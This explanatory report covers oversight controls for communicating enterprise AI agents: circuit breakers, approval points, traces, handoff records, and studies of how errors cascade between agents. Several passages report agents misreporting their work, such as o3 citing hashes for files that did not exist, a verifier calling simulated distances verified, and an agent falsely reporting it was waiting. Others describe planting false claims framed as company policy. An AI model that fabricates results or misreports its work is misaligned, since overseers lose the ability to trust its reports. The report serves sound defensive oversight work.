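# Human circuit breakers and transparency checkpoints for enterprise AI agents that communicate with one another

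## Communicating agents in a company and the controls placed on them

An AI agent is a language model combined with software that lets it plan a step, act through tools, observe the result and repeat. Companies use agents to answer customers, write code and process documents, and some now connect several agents so that the output of one becomes the input of the next. Controls on these connected systems include transparency checkpoints, which show the exchanges between agents to a person who can read them, and human circuit breakers, which let a person halt the work. Companies need these controls because a group of agents can complete a chain of decisions before any employee reviews the first one.

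### Agents, orchestrators and handoffs

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for Australia's industry department, divide an agent into a model, a harness and a scaffold. The model does the planning. The harness is the software that runs a repeating cycle of planning, acting and observing, turning the model's output into actions and feeding the outcomes back as new input. The scaffold gives the model access to particular tools, services and memory. This division matters for control because a language model only produces text. A payment happens when the harness translates some of that text into a request to the bank, and software at that point can hold the request back regardless of what the model wrote. Reid and colleagues also treat the repeating cycle as what makes a program an agent. By that definition, a program that sends an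 invoice to a language model once and files the answer is not an agent, though a vendor might sell it as one.

In the same study, two agents form a multi-agent system as soon as one can affect what the other does or knows. The channel may be a structured call from one program to another, a message in ordinary language, or a file that both read and write. Shared files are easy to overlook because they can connect agents without anyone having planned it. For example, two assistants that work for different employees are connected if they edit the same spreadsheet.

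In planned systems, an agent called an orchestrator often directs the others by dividing a task and assigning them the parts. A sub-agent is one that another agent starts or directs. In an example from a healthcare organisation that Deloitte interviewed in 2026, a patient asks for an urgent appointment and for details of the copay, the patient's own share of the bill. One agent looks for nearby clinics with free slots while another retrieves the insurance policy, and an orchestrator combines the two answers into one reply. Raconteur, a business publication, calls an orchestrator a "supervisor agent", which can mislead because the supervisor is software and there may be no person watching.

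A handoff is the passing of a message, result or task from one agent to another. Each agent works from its own context, the text given to its model, so a sub-agent has only what the handoff and its own tools supply. Reid and colleagues found that some tightly limited customer-service systems pass on the original context in full, sometimes in a fixed format, which leaves little room for misunderstanding. Other designs pass on only a result or a summary, which reduces the text to process but gives the receiving agent a conclusion without the evidence for it.

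### What MCP and A2A carry

Two published protocols cover different parts of this traffic. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 to connect AI applications with external systems (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026). In the MCP specification, the host is the AI application, the client is a connector inside it, and the server is a program that offers data to read, prompt templates, and tools, which are functions the model can have executed. In an accounts department, one server might give access to the mailbox and another to the bank's payment function. Requests use JSON-RPC, a plain format in which one program names a function and its arguments and the other returns a result.

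According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the July 2026 revision removed sessions from the protocol, so each request now stands alone. A server that needs to connect a call to an earlier one issues a handle, which later calls carry as an ordinary argument. Because the protocol no longer supplies a session ID for grouping the calls of one run, a company that wants to review a whole run has to link its calls some other way.

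The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google published in 2025 and later handed to the Linux Foundation, covers exchanges between agents. An agent publishes a "card", a machine-readable description of what it can do, where to reach it and how callers must identify themselves. When another agent sends it a message, it can open a task with an ID and a status, such as working, waiting for input, completed or failed. It returns results as "artifacts", such as a document or a set of data fields. The calling agent receives the messages, status and results, but not the tools, memory or intermediate steps behind them.

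Agents inside one program can work without either protocol, and neither protocol checks whether a message's content is true. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) lists authorization among the components, but authorization only determines who may make a call. A message from a permitted sender is still valid if it has the wrong amount in the right field.

### An invented example

A hypothetical manufacturer, used as an example throughout, runs four agents in its accounts department. The first reads supplier invoices and writes out the supplier's name, the invoice number and the amount. The second matches each invoice to a purchase order. The third maintains the supplier records, and the fourth releases payments. One morning the first agent misreads a €12,400 invoice as €124,000.

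The first agent's output looks valid because the supplier exists, the invoice number is correct, and the amount is in the right format. If the handoff contains only these fields and not the invoice itself, the second agent cannot see the misreading directly. It may still find the mismatch if the order is for €12,400, but it may miss it if the order is a standing one with a ceiling of €200,000. A cascade is an error that spreads through the system as later agents accept it and build on it.

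### The controls and their names

A trace records a run's messages, tool calls, results and changes of state in order. For an invoice, it would contain the first agent's reading, the second agent's match to an order and the call that paid the supplier. Traces grow long, and few people read them through. A transparency checkpoint is a set point in the work where messages and state are in a form that a person can inspect, whether or not the work stops. After the matching step, for example, a screen might show a clerk the scanned invoice beside the extracted amount and the order. It could also show the amount's provenance. Provenance is the record of where a fact or file came from and on what evidence.

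An approval point is a transparency checkpoint where work waits until a person accepts, changes or rejects the next action. It prevents a payment from going out while a clerk is still reading, which can happen if she only has a screen to monitor.

A breaker is a control outside the agents that blocks further action when a limit is crossed or a person trips it. For example, the manufacturer might block all payments once the total to any one supplier passes €50,000 in a day. The control is outside the agents because a model may fail to follow a limit written into its instructions, whereas a limit in the payment software holds whatever the model does. A human circuit breaker is a breaker that a person can trip, or that stays open (blocking action, as an open electrical breaker blocks current) until a person resets it.

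The name "circuit breaker" comes from electrical engineering, where a breaker interrupts a circuit when the current exceeds a safe level and, unlike a fuse, can be reused. Michael Nygard brought the idea into software design with his book *Release It!* (2007). In his pattern, a component temporarily stops calling a failing service so that the failure does not spread to everything that depends on it. The pattern responds to calls that fail visibly, but the misread invoice is harder to handle because every call in the chain succeeds.

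In 2024 Andy Zou and colleagues used the name "circuit breakers" for an unrelated technique, a training method that disrupts a model's internal representations when they lead towards harmful output. They presented it as an alternative to training models to refuse harmful requests. The method changes the model itself and does not give employees a way to stop an agent.

Usage varies for the other terms too. Raconteur uses "human checkpoints" for points where an employee verifies high-risk outcomes, which are approval points in the sense above. Reid and colleagues write of "approval checkpoints" in the harness. Software engineers also use "checkpoint" for a saved copy of a system's state, which is not intended for anyone to read. Das and Aryan (2026), in *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance*, report a debate among technology suppliers about a "kill switch", usually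 a means of shutting down an agent or a whole system. Sharda Tickoo of the security company TrendAI told them that the switch should be the last line of defence and that limiting the damage from a wrong decision is the bigger challenge. A company buying a product with "checkpoints" would benefit from asking whether work stops at them and who can restart it.

A judge model, which is a language model that checks the output of other agents, can perform some checks without a person. The manufacturer could use one to compare each extracted amount with the scanned invoice. The catch rate of a judge model or a human reviewer is the share of real errors it detects. A false trip is a halt when nothing was wrong, as when the €50,000 limit blocks a genuine order for new machinery. The catch rate needs to be considered alongside the frequency of false trips, because a breaker that halted everything would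 catch every error but be useless.

Stopping the work does not repair the damage already done. Rollback restores an earlier saved state, so it would return the third agent's supplier records to what they were before the invoice arrived, but it cannot recover money that has left the bank. Recovering the money requires compensation, which is a new action that offsets one that cannot be erased. In this case, the manufacturer asks the supplier for a refund of €111,600.

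### In the loop and on the loop

These controls assume different roles for people. A person is "in the loop" when an action needs her approval, and "on the loop" when the agents act by themselves while she watches and may step in. In the example, a clerk in the loop is asked to approve the €124,000 payment, while a clerk on the loop has to notice it in time among many others on a dashboard.

If the clerk in the loop is away, payments wait and some suppliers are paid late, whereas payments still go out if the clerk on the loop is away. Watching takes less labour per payment, but Reid and colleagues point out that oversight in general requires a reviewer who can understand the agents' decisions and keep up with their pace and volume. Adding agents makes both harder. Reid and colleagues also warn that a failure can spread through a system faster than a person can intervene. In that case, the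 watcher has little practical power to step in unless a breaker has already slowed or stopped the work.

A company can use different arrangements for different actions. Amit Verma of the software firm Neuron7.ai suggested to Das and Aryan that some actions can run directly, some require confirmation, and some should never be available to the model. The manufacturer could let the second agent match orders freely, require a signature for payments above €10,000, and give no agent the power to change a supplier's bank details. Under the signature rule, the clerk would see the misread invoice, but would also see the correct one and still have to tell them apart.

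### How far companies had got in 2026

Many surveys count companies that use any agents at all, which reveals little about agents that communicate. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,719 people that the consulting firm McKinsey ran in May and June 2026. Among respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% were scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. A company with one agent in its IT help desk and another in marketing would count towards these figures even if the two were not linked.

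In KPMG's *AI Investment and Agent Deployment Hold Steady Amid Growing Focus on Pragmatism* (2026), 53% of 204 US leaders at companies with revenue of at least $1 billion said they had deployed agents. Only 18% said they orchestrated several agents across workflows, up from 9% a quarter earlier. That 18% is about 37 people, so the increase is more believable than its exact pace. TechInformed reported that KPMG's worldwide first-quarter survey also found 9% of organisations orchestrating agents across workflows, with a further 17% developing or implementing multi-agent systems.

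Deloitte, another consulting firm, surveyed 501 US leaders between April and June. Its *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026) reports that 15% had scaled, orchestrated use of several agents, with many of these deployments in low-risk applications. The survey covered only organisations that were at least piloting agents, so the share among all companies must be lower. In a survey of 500 enterprises by the IT company Infosys and the research firm HfS, which Das and Aryan cite, almost 60% said that their most advanced agents performed simple, rules-based tasks. None of these sponsors is disinterested, because HfS advises companies on technology and the others sell help with adopting AI.

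Reid and colleagues consulted insurers, financial firms, online marketplaces and start-ups instead of polling executives, and their estimate was lower. They call multi-agent coordination by design "rare" in mid-2026, with coding tools that start their own sub-agents as the main exception. The estimates probably differ partly because people count different things. In some customer-service systems, a router agent passes each question to a specialist agent. An executive may reasonably call that orchestration, but Reid and colleagues describe it as a single handoff, often with only one agent active at a time. By either definition, an accounts department with four linked agents that can pay suppliers was ahead of common practice.

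Leaders expect people to move from approving agents' actions to overseeing them. In Deloitte's survey, 61% thought that most of their agents would be largely autonomous within four years, with humans mainly overseeing them. A more recent survey suggests the opposite, at least in the near term. The trade publication VentureBeat asked organisations with autonomous agents whether they let some changes to live software and systems go ahead on automated test results, without human review, or were preparing to do so within a year. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that 56% said yes in August, down from 75% in July. The 19-point drop in one month may partly reflect who happened to answer.

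## How one agent's error spreads to the others

In the hypothetical accounts department, the misread €124,000 passes through three handoffs before the department pays anything. The matching agent, which does not receive the scan, reports that the amount falls within the supplier's standing order. The third agent enters the amount in the supplier's record as money owed. When the fourth agent prepares the payment, its context holds an amount, a match and a record that agree with one another. All three depend on a single reading of the scan, but the fourth agent cannot tell that from the text it receives.

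### Why receiving agents accept a wrong input

Errors spread partly because of the form of the messages. Reid and colleagues list free-text handoffs among the conditions for a cascade, because in ordinary language a wrong output can be phrased in many ways that make it look valid. In their example, a company chatbot asks a booking agent in plain sentences for a contractor's flights to Sydney. The booking agent fills the gaps with its usual assumptions, treats the traveller as an executive based at head office, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. With a structured form, the empty fields for airport and cabin class would have made it stop and ask. But a form mainly exposes missing values, so it may not catch an error like the misread invoice, which has a value in every field.

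A receiving agent also tends to accept its input without checking it. The matching agent's instructions are to match invoices to orders, so it takes the amount as given. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Obada Kraishan in which agents worked with deliberately faulty tools. The agents flagged an explicit error message in 91% of trials, but a plausible wrong value in only 59%. A misread amount is also a plausible wrong value, but it comes from another agent rather than a tool, so the 59% is only a rough guide.

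Finally, no agent compares the result with the original task, which was to pay the supplier what it is owed. Reid and colleagues call this a task verification gap. Each agent can do its own part correctly, and €124,000 is below the ceiling of the standing order. Comparing the payment with the scan would reveal the error, but no one is assigned to do that.

Later agents do repair some early mistakes. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) measured how many in a line of three agents: a planner that proposed an answer, an executor that worked on the task with that answer in view, and a critic that reviewed the result. Eight combinations of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each answered 673 multiple-choice questions on logic, programming and exam subjects, for a total of 5,384 runs. The planner was wrong in 901 runs and the final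 answer was wrong in about 690, so the two later agents reduced the number of wrong answers by a little under a quarter. Both could read the original question and redo the work from scratch. The matching agent never sees the scan, so it is probably less likely to correct the amount.

Barrak also credits a structured handoff with large gains over a simpler pipeline. With Claude in all three roles, accuracy on the programming questions rose from 61% to 98%. Most of that gain probably did not come from the handoff, because Claude got 54% of those questions right working alone but 96% as the planner in the structured pipeline, before any handoff. The planner's different instructions are a more likely cause. On the logic questions, the same change made no difference to Claude's accuracy. The result is better evidence for improving the first agent than for relying on the agents that follow it.

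### Cascades, false consensus and drift

False consensus occurs when agents that were supposed to check or outvote one another reach the same wrong conclusion. Suppose the manufacturer has three agents read each scan and takes the majority answer. If all three run on the same model, they may misread the smudged decimal point in the same way and all vote for €124,000. Unlike in a cascade, no error has passed between them. Reid and colleagues also describe a second route to false consensus, in which the agents discuss the answer and each one shifts towards what the others have already said. To prevent this, they suggest hiding the other answers until each agent has given its own and varying the order in which agents contribute, but neither measure helps when the agents make the same error independently.

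Drift is slower and has no clear starting point. Agents that share records adapt to one another's use of them, until the records no longer match the facts. The third agent in the accounts department might start writing "verified" beside suppliers whose bank details have not changed. The payment agent might then take "verified" to mean that somebody had phoned the supplier. After a year, hundreds of records could carry the label even though nobody had made a call. Each agent would have reasoned sensibly from what it read, so an investigator might not find any step that was wrong.

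A 2025 case in AI Village started as a cascade and turned into drift. AI Digest, a project of the non-profit Sage, runs this public experiment, in which agents from several companies share a group chat and file storage, and each has its own computer and memory. Four agents were organising an event in San Francisco when OpenAI's o3 referred to a 93-person mailing list that did not exist. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, o3 told Claude Sonnet to look up the list, and Sonnet created an empty file called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93". Reid and colleagues report that every agent that later came across the file treated it as proof that the list existed.

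The four agents searched for the list for four days, although several people told them that it had never existed. Claude Opus tried to rebuild the list from its own mailbox. A timeline by AI Digest records that o3 reported SHA-256 hashes, which are fingerprints computed from a file's contents, for files that did not exist. Reid and colleagues estimate that each agent spent more than eight hours on the search. The error spread even though the agents came from different companies.

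This is one case, from an experiment with few of the controls a company would want, but it suggests why correcting the agents in conversation had so little effect. AI Digest's timeline traces the belief to the agents' memories, where they had all recorded the list. A correction in the chat added one message contradicting the belief, but the agents could still reread their memories and the empty file.

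### How fast an error spreads in a connected group

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) model the spread of a single false claim with mathematics similar to that used for epidemics. An agent has adopted the claim if its output states the claim or depends on it, so an agent that calculates tax on €124,000 has adopted the error even if it never repeats the figure. The model tracks each agent's probability of adoption, s, from one round of messages to the next. Coverage is the average of s over all agents. Xie and colleagues call it false consensus when coverage stays above a set threshold for several rounds. This definition is broader than the usage above because it requires no vote or discussion.

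Two numbers drive the model. The passing probability β is the chance that a message from an agent that has adopted the claim leads one of its readers to adopt it in the next round. The recovery rate δ is the chance that an agent drops the claim during a round, whether through its own correction, an outside check or simple forgetting. An agent's probability in the next round is then

s(next) = (1 − δ)·s + (1 − s)·f

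The first part covers an agent that already holds the claim and keeps it. The second covers an agent that does not hold it yet and picks it up from at least one of the agents it reads. If it reads three others with adoption probabilities a, b and c, then

f = 1 − (1 − β·a)(1 − β·b)(1 − β·c)

Each bracket is the chance that one of those messages fails to pass the claim on. Multiplying the brackets assumes the messages are independent, which is a simplification because two agents may repeat the same source in the same words.

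When hardly any agent holds the claim, a, b and c are small and f is close to β·(a + b + c). The whole system then grows or shrinks by a factor of roughly 1 − δ + β·ρ(A) per round. Here A is the message graph written as a table, with a 1 wherever one agent reads another and a 0 elsewhere. The spectral radius ρ(A) is the size of that table's largest eigenvalue. In less technical terms, it is the rate at which the number of possible message routes multiplies as the routes get longer. In a group of four where everyone reads everyone else, each route can continue to any of three other agents, so ρ(A) = 3. The factor exceeds 1, and the error grows in its early stage, when

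β·ρ(A) > δ

Suppose the manufacturer puts its four agents in one group chat. Xie and colleagues fitted β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025 to a fully connected group of five agents. Borrowing those values for four agents gives 0.37 × 3 = 1.11, far above δ. The early growth factor is about 2.09, so the expected number of agents holding the error roughly doubles in the first round. Under the full formula, if one agent has certainly adopted the error at the start, each of the other three has a 37% chance of holding it after one round. In the second round, f is 0.52, because each of them now reads two possible carriers besides the original one, and the chance rises to 69%. After the third round it is 87%.

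To prevent early growth, a control that only lowers β would have to cut it by almost 98%, to below 0.025 ÷ 3, or about 0.008. A control that only raises δ cannot prevent early growth with these values, because δ would have to exceed 1.11 and a probability cannot exceed 1. A combination could work if, for example, checks on messages lowered β to 0.1 and the agents dropped the error at a rate above 30% per round.

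The exact thresholds depend on the fitted values of β and δ. For a four-agent group under attack, Xie and colleagues obtained β = 0.26 and δ = 0.10. With those values, β would still have to fall by a factor of nearly eight, to below 0.033, or δ would have to rise by a similar factor, to above 0.78.

A control that misses the threshold can still help, because business tasks end. With β at 0.05 and δ at 0.025, the growth condition still holds, but each of the other agents has only about a 15% chance of adopting the error within three rounds, compared with 87% before. When Xie and colleagues added a message filter they had designed to the four-agent group, the condition still held, but final coverage fell from 76% to between 8% and 17%. In a short task, slowing the error may be enough to let a person catch it, but the threshold matters more when agents share a memory for months.

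The fitted numbers come from an artificial test. Xie and colleagues gave one agent a random codeword, let the agents exchange messages for five rounds, and counted an agent as affected if its output contained the exact codeword. They repeated this 20 times for each arrangement. Agents have no reason to reject a codeword, since it contradicts nothing, so the test measures copying more than belief. In a separate experiment with realistic tasks, an undisguised false claim almost never reached the final result, except in one framework on mathematics problems, where it did so in 47% of runs. When the researchers presented the claim as company policy or as verified by an administrator, it reached the final result in at least 85% of runs in five of the six frameworks. The misread amount falls somewhere between these cases, because it is not presented with special authority but comes from the agent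 whose job is to supply it.

### Chains, hubs and groups

The four agents in the accounts department actually work in a one-way chain, where the growth condition is unreliable. Messages in a chain can only move forward and soon run out of agents to reach, so ρ(A) = 0. The condition then becomes 0 > δ, which is never true, so it predicts no early growth. Yet in the codeword test, the five-agent chain (called "layered" by Xie and colleagues) reached 92% coverage, with a fitted β of 0.92.

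Both results can be right because they concern different things. The condition describes whether an error can keep multiplying in a system where messages circulate. An error in a chain cannot, but it can still reach every agent once on its way to the end, and one pass is enough to cause a wrong payment. Xie and colleagues fit the full formula to the chain, and it closely matches the measured coverage. They do not comment on the zero, and the threshold margins they tabulate are for a hub arrangement and a fully connected group. They warn that the condition is a theoretical heuristic and not a calibrated predictor of risk.

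Another of their arrangements casts more doubt on using the condition to rank designs. It was the same chain, except that each neighbouring pair had a 30% chance of a channel back to the earlier agent. One such channel is enough to raise ρ(A) from 0 to 1 and satisfy the condition, but coverage was 82%, lower than in the plain chain.

For a chain, it is more useful to multiply the probabilities of an error passing each handoff. If that probability, β, is 0.92, an error made by the first of four agents reaches the last in a single pass with probability 0.92 × 0.92 × 0.92, or 78%. A check that cuts the probability at the second handoff to 0.2 lowers this to 17%. The check reduces the risk for every agent after it, because the error can reach them only through that handoff. In a group chat, the error could still spread by other routes.

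In a hub arrangement, an orchestrator exchanges messages with workers that do not read one another's messages, and the spread of an error depends most on where it starts. Xie and colleagues planted a false notice in the instructions of either the orchestrator or a worker. When the error started at the orchestrator, the infection rate was 100% in both the LangGraph and CrewAI frameworks. When it started at a worker, the rate was 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI. An ordinary mistake might spread less, because models give special weight to their standing instructions. The gap still makes the orchestrator's output a good candidate for the most careful check.

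Yubin Kim and colleagues compared arrangements on a larger scale in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025). Compared with a single agent, agents that worked separately and pooled their results only at the end amplified errors 17.2 times, while agents under a central orchestrator amplified them 4.4 times. The separate agents exchanged no messages, so the larger factor reflects the lack of anyone to catch mistakes, not errors spreading between agents. The factors also don't measure how much more often tasks fail. If a single agent fails one task in ten, no arrangement can fail more than ten times as often.

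More connections between agents can help as well as harm. Wang and colleagues summarise a study by Jinhao Zhou and colleagues, who introduced faults into messages between agents in 29,000 runs. A flat arrangement kept 53% of its task success because the correct evidence could still arrive by another route, while sequential and hierarchical arrangements kept about 3%. So the group chat that carries the €124,000 figure to everyone could also carry the scan to an agent able to notice that the two differ. Whether more connections help or harm depends on whether the agents receive evidence along with each other's conclusions.

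### What 95 failed runs contained

Wang and colleagues examined records of systems that had failed without planted errors, because experiments that plant errors cannot show where errors start on their own. The study covers 95 failures from six multi-agent systems, drawn from two public collections. Of these, 88 come from Who&When, which contains 184 failed attempts at research questions. Some of those attempts were made by Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs agents that browse, read files and write code, and others by CaptainAgent teams, in which a manager assembles a group of experts. The remaining seven failures come from the second collection, MAD, and involve other systems.

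Anthropic's Claude, an AI model, annotated the runs. A separate instance read each run in full and filled in a record with 38 fields, including the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure, any evidence against that choice, and the controls that could have reached the fault. There is no measure of agreement with human annotators on these records. The Who&When collection has human labels for the decisive mistake, and the model's choice of origin fell within one step of that label in 59% of the runs. It was earlier in 37 runs and later in 11. Some difference is natural, since the origin may be a wrong assumption in a plan and the decisive mistake may be a later action based on it.

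Errors in the Who&When runs began early, at a median of 18% of the way through, and the median distance from there to the visible failure was another 67% of the run. In a 50-step run, the error would occur at about step 9 and the failure more than 30 steps later. In 42% of the 95 runs, the error began as a wrong decision by an agent that had adequate information. In another 26% it began as a fabrication, such as a lookup result for a search that no agent had performed, and in 11% as an observation that an agent misread or dropped, like the misread invoice. In ten of the CaptainAgent runs, the error occurred in the first handoff, when the manager gave its experts a garbled or substituted version of the task.

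In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), something in the record contradicted the error before the failure became visible. Agents acted on this evidence in only seven runs. In 41 runs, an agent had the evidence in its input and never mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One verifying agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. The 72% probably overstates how obvious the evidence was, because a reader who knows that a run failed will find contradictions more easily than an agent in the middle of the work. Even so, the system often contained the information needed for a correction, and a reviewer with access to the full trace could have used it.

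Noticing a problem did not lead to a full repair either. An agent, tool or verifier flagged a deviation in 29 runs, and some response followed in 34, usually a retry or a new plan. Four responses removed part of the error, and none removed all of it. Typically the new plan changed the next action but kept the false belief, so the same loop returned in a different form. The lack of full repairs is partly due to the sample, which contained no successful runs, because a run in which agents found and removed the error would probably have succeeded. Wang and colleagues did find earlier mistakes that agents had repaired before a different mistake caused the failure. The study therefore describes how repair fails but does not estimate how often it works.

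Some failures did not come from any agent. In 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs in the full Who&When collection, the model provider's content filter stopped the orchestrator. In 25 of those runs, the software running the agents then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Human annotators blamed an agent other than the orchestrator in 21 of the 25. This finding comes from a simple text search and does not depend on the AI annotator. A company tracing an error back through its agents would also need to check the software that runs them.

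For each run, the annotator also listed the controls that could have detected the error and reached the part of the system containing it, and picked the most direct one.

| Control | Runs it could have reached | Runs where it was the most direct |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judge model | 70 (74%) | 11 |
| Task contract: goal, limits and acceptance criteria fixed at the start | 64 (67%) | 17 |
| Checking a belief against the outside environment before acting on it | 41 (43%) | 17 |
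| Rule for ending stalled or looping runs | 38 (40%) | 14 |
| Provenance on stored facts | 36 (38%) | 20 |
| Human review | 31 (33%) | 0 |
| Rules that test each action before it runs | 30 (32%) | 3 |
| Software tests and similar fixed checks | 20 (21%) | 8 |
| Enforced protocol for coordination between agents | 18 (19%) | 4 |
| Separating data from instructions | 4 (4%) | 1 |
| Restoring a saved state | 1 (1%) | 0 |

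Wang and colleagues did not rerun any task with a control in place, so these figures are judgements of how many runs each control could have reached, not measurements of how many errors it would have caught. A judge model could have read the contradicting evidence in 74% of runs, but it might still have missed it, as the agents did. Provenance has a lower total but was most often the direct remedy, mainly for fabrications, which a rule against storing unsourced facts would have rejected. The same rule would help less with the misread invoice, because the €124,000 has a source and the agent read it wrongly. The last row also needs care, because a saved state does not detect the error that makes going back necessary. In a separate field, the annotator judged that going back to just before the fault would have been enough in 35 runs.

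All the runs took place in sandboxes, where the agents answered questions or wrote programs without changing any shared or outside system. The proportions could differ in an accounts department, where an agent can send money and a rule that tests each payment matters more.

The figures for human review are the least certain in the table, because no people took part in the runs and the annotator had to imagine a reviewer. Wang and colleagues assume a reviewer with attention to spare, the authority to intervene, and a file containing the proposed action and its evidence. But a clerk who receives only the payment request sees the same matching entries as the fourth agent and has as little reason to object. If she also had the scan, she could spot the extra zero in a few seconds.

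## Making agents' messages and work steps readable to people

The manufacturer already has the scan that would show the clerk the extra zero, but she has no way to trace the payment request back to it through three earlier agents and perhaps dozens of logged events. To make that possible, the software around the agents has to record each event, link the events that belong to the same invoice, and group them into steps that an accounts manager would recognise, such as "invoice read" and "payment prepared".

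### Recording events and linking them

Each entry in the trace has to identify exactly which agent produced it. If the manufacturer runs three copies of the invoice reader on busy mornings, the label "invoice reader" doesn't show which copy acted. Reid and colleagues recommend giving each running instance a persistent ID, tied to a named person who is responsible for its configuration and behaviour. They also advise against shared credentials. If all four agents used one service account, the bank's records would show the same user whichever agent sent a payment.

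A run identifier ties the events together. The software creates one when the invoice arrives and attaches it to every later message and tool call, including those of sub-agents. A company might once have used MCP's session IDs for this. Each event should also carry the ID of the event that triggered it, because several agents may work at once and timestamps alone do not show which message led to which action.

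Messages and tool calls mostly show what the agents tried to do. To show what changed, the log needs the value of a record before and after each edit, such as the supplier's balance before and after the third agent added €124,000. Reid and colleagues also suggest logging what each agent inferred from its input. The matching agent might record "amount is below the order's ceiling, no discrepancy". An investigator could then see that it had compared the amount only with the ceiling.

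Companies can get much of this from tools built on OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for software logs and traces. A trace is a tree of "spans", each of which is a timed record of one operation. A span includes its own ID, the ID of the trace and the ID of the span that started it. The 2025 versions of the project's conventions for generative AI define spans for calling a model, using a tool and invoking an agent. Standard fields hold the model's name, the number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), the agent's name and ID, and the tool's name.

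Those versions made the text of prompts and replies optional and recommended that tools leave it out by default, since it can be long and sensitive. A default trace of the invoice run would show that the reader called a model and that the matching agent ran next, but not the €124,000. The conventions also had no standard fields for the evidence behind a value, the authority for an action, or a business record before and after a change, so a company would have to add these itself. The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) found that public research collections of agent traces also differ in format, level of detail and collection method.

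Recording the full text creates a privacy problem. An invoice from a sole trader shows a name, a home address and bank details, and a complete log might copy these at every handoff. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to hold only the personal data they need for a given purpose, and only for as long as they need it, but an investigator may want the text months later. Reid and colleagues describe a design in which agents handle placeholders, and trusted software checks permissions and fills in the real values at the end. They propose it to stop agents leaking data, but it would also keep bank details out of the log. It would not work for the amount, because the clerk has to compare that with the scan.

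### The handoff record

A log of free-text messages can be complete and still hard to use, because the reader has to work out what each agent was asking for. Reid and colleagues recommend wrapping each handoff in a fixed set of fields written for the person overseeing the work. The first agent's handoff to the second might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Run | 2026-0417, handoff 1, 09:14 |
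| Sender | Invoice reader, instance R-2 |
| Receiver | Order matcher, instance M-1 |
| Objective | Pay the supplier what it is owed on invoice 8841 |
| Evidence | Scan of invoice 8841, page 1, with an image of the line showing the total. Amount read: €124,000. No second reading |
| Authority | May read invoices and pass on the results. May not change supplier records or make payments. Owner: accounts payable manager |
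| Proposed action | Match invoice 8841 to a purchase order at €124,000 |

The objective field contains the original task, not just the matching agent's part of it, so anyone who opens the record can check whether the proposed action serves that task. The evidence field shows the image beside the amount. Later handoffs would need to include the same link, because the clerk sees the payment request, not the first handoff.

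Software outside the agents should fill in the run, sender and authority lines, since an agent could get any of them wrong. Even then, the authority line only informs the reader. Reid and colleagues argue that a message from another agent should never count as proof of permission, and that the system should check current permissions at every privileged action. Otherwise the matching agent, which isn't allowed to make payments, could get one made by asking an agent that is.

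Fixed fields also lose information. If the supplier had written "deposit only, balance to follow" on the invoice, the record above would have no place for it. A free-text note would solve that but let some ambiguity back in.

Files that several agents share need similar labels. In the AI Village case, an empty file was enough to convince agents that a mailing list existed. Reid and colleagues suggest tagging every change to a shared file with its author and the evidence for it, which would have shown whether an agent had found the file or just made it. The tag has to describe the check itself, because "Clerk phoned the supplier on 3 March" is harder to misread than "verified", the label that drifted in the manufacturer's supplier records.

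### Views for people who will not read the log

Whole traces are too long for most people to read. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) used LongRCA, a collection of 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps. Giving a model one whole trace took about 52,000 tokens, or around 40,000 words of ordinary English.

Often very little of an agent's log matters. Wang and colleagues describe a run in a simulated software company, where an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the location of some code. The agent renamed its chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The log contains 201 events, but only the new account name and the misdirected message changed anything outside the agent. A log of only outside changes would have been two lines long and made the problem obvious.

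The same filter would not be enough for the invoice, because it would show the entry in the supplier's record and the payment but not the misreading, which changed nothing outside the agents when it happened. A view by business step would have four lines: invoice read, order matched, supplier record updated, payment prepared. Each line would show the amount, its source and any check on it, and link to the underlying events. The manager would see "€124,000, from scan" on the first line and "€124,000, from previous agent" on the other three.

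For larger systems, a graph of who told whom what shows the same thing. Each node is an agent's turn, and each arrow represents information passed from one turn to another. For the misread invoice, every arrow carrying the amount would trace back to one node, the first agent's reading of the scan.

Software can draw some of these arrows without a language model. Luo and colleagues' method works backwards from the final result, linking steps through recorded assignments and through recurring numbers, identifiers and quoted phrases. It ignores items that were already in the task and items that appear in more than about a quarter of the run's records, because common items don't help identify a particular step. In a run as short as the manufacturer's, €124,000 might appear in too many records to pass that filter, so the company would have to adjust the filter.

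Other tools search, group and summarise many traces at once. Reid and colleagues give Docent as an example. With such a tool, the manager could search for every invoice that instance R-2 had read that morning, in case it had misread others. A summary written by a model can leave out an important detail, so each line should link to the original events.

Several research groups have run user studies of tools that make agents' work easier to read. In *DiLLS* (2026), twelve people who had built multi-agent systems diagnosed two failed runs each, with 20 minutes per run. They used a chronological log for one run and a three-layer display for the other, which went from the overall plan down to single operations. They reported an average of 2.25 failures with the log and 3.67 with the layered display. Their confidence was also higher with the layered display, at 4.5 on a five-point scale compared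 with 3.4 for the log.

The study had no list of correct answers, so it is unclear how many of the extra failures were real. People agreed more when they used the layered display, and all three who examined a run named the same 58% of the failures found in it, compared with 20% with the log. But the display marked plans and actions as failed, so people who read the same marks would tend to agree even if the marks were wrong.

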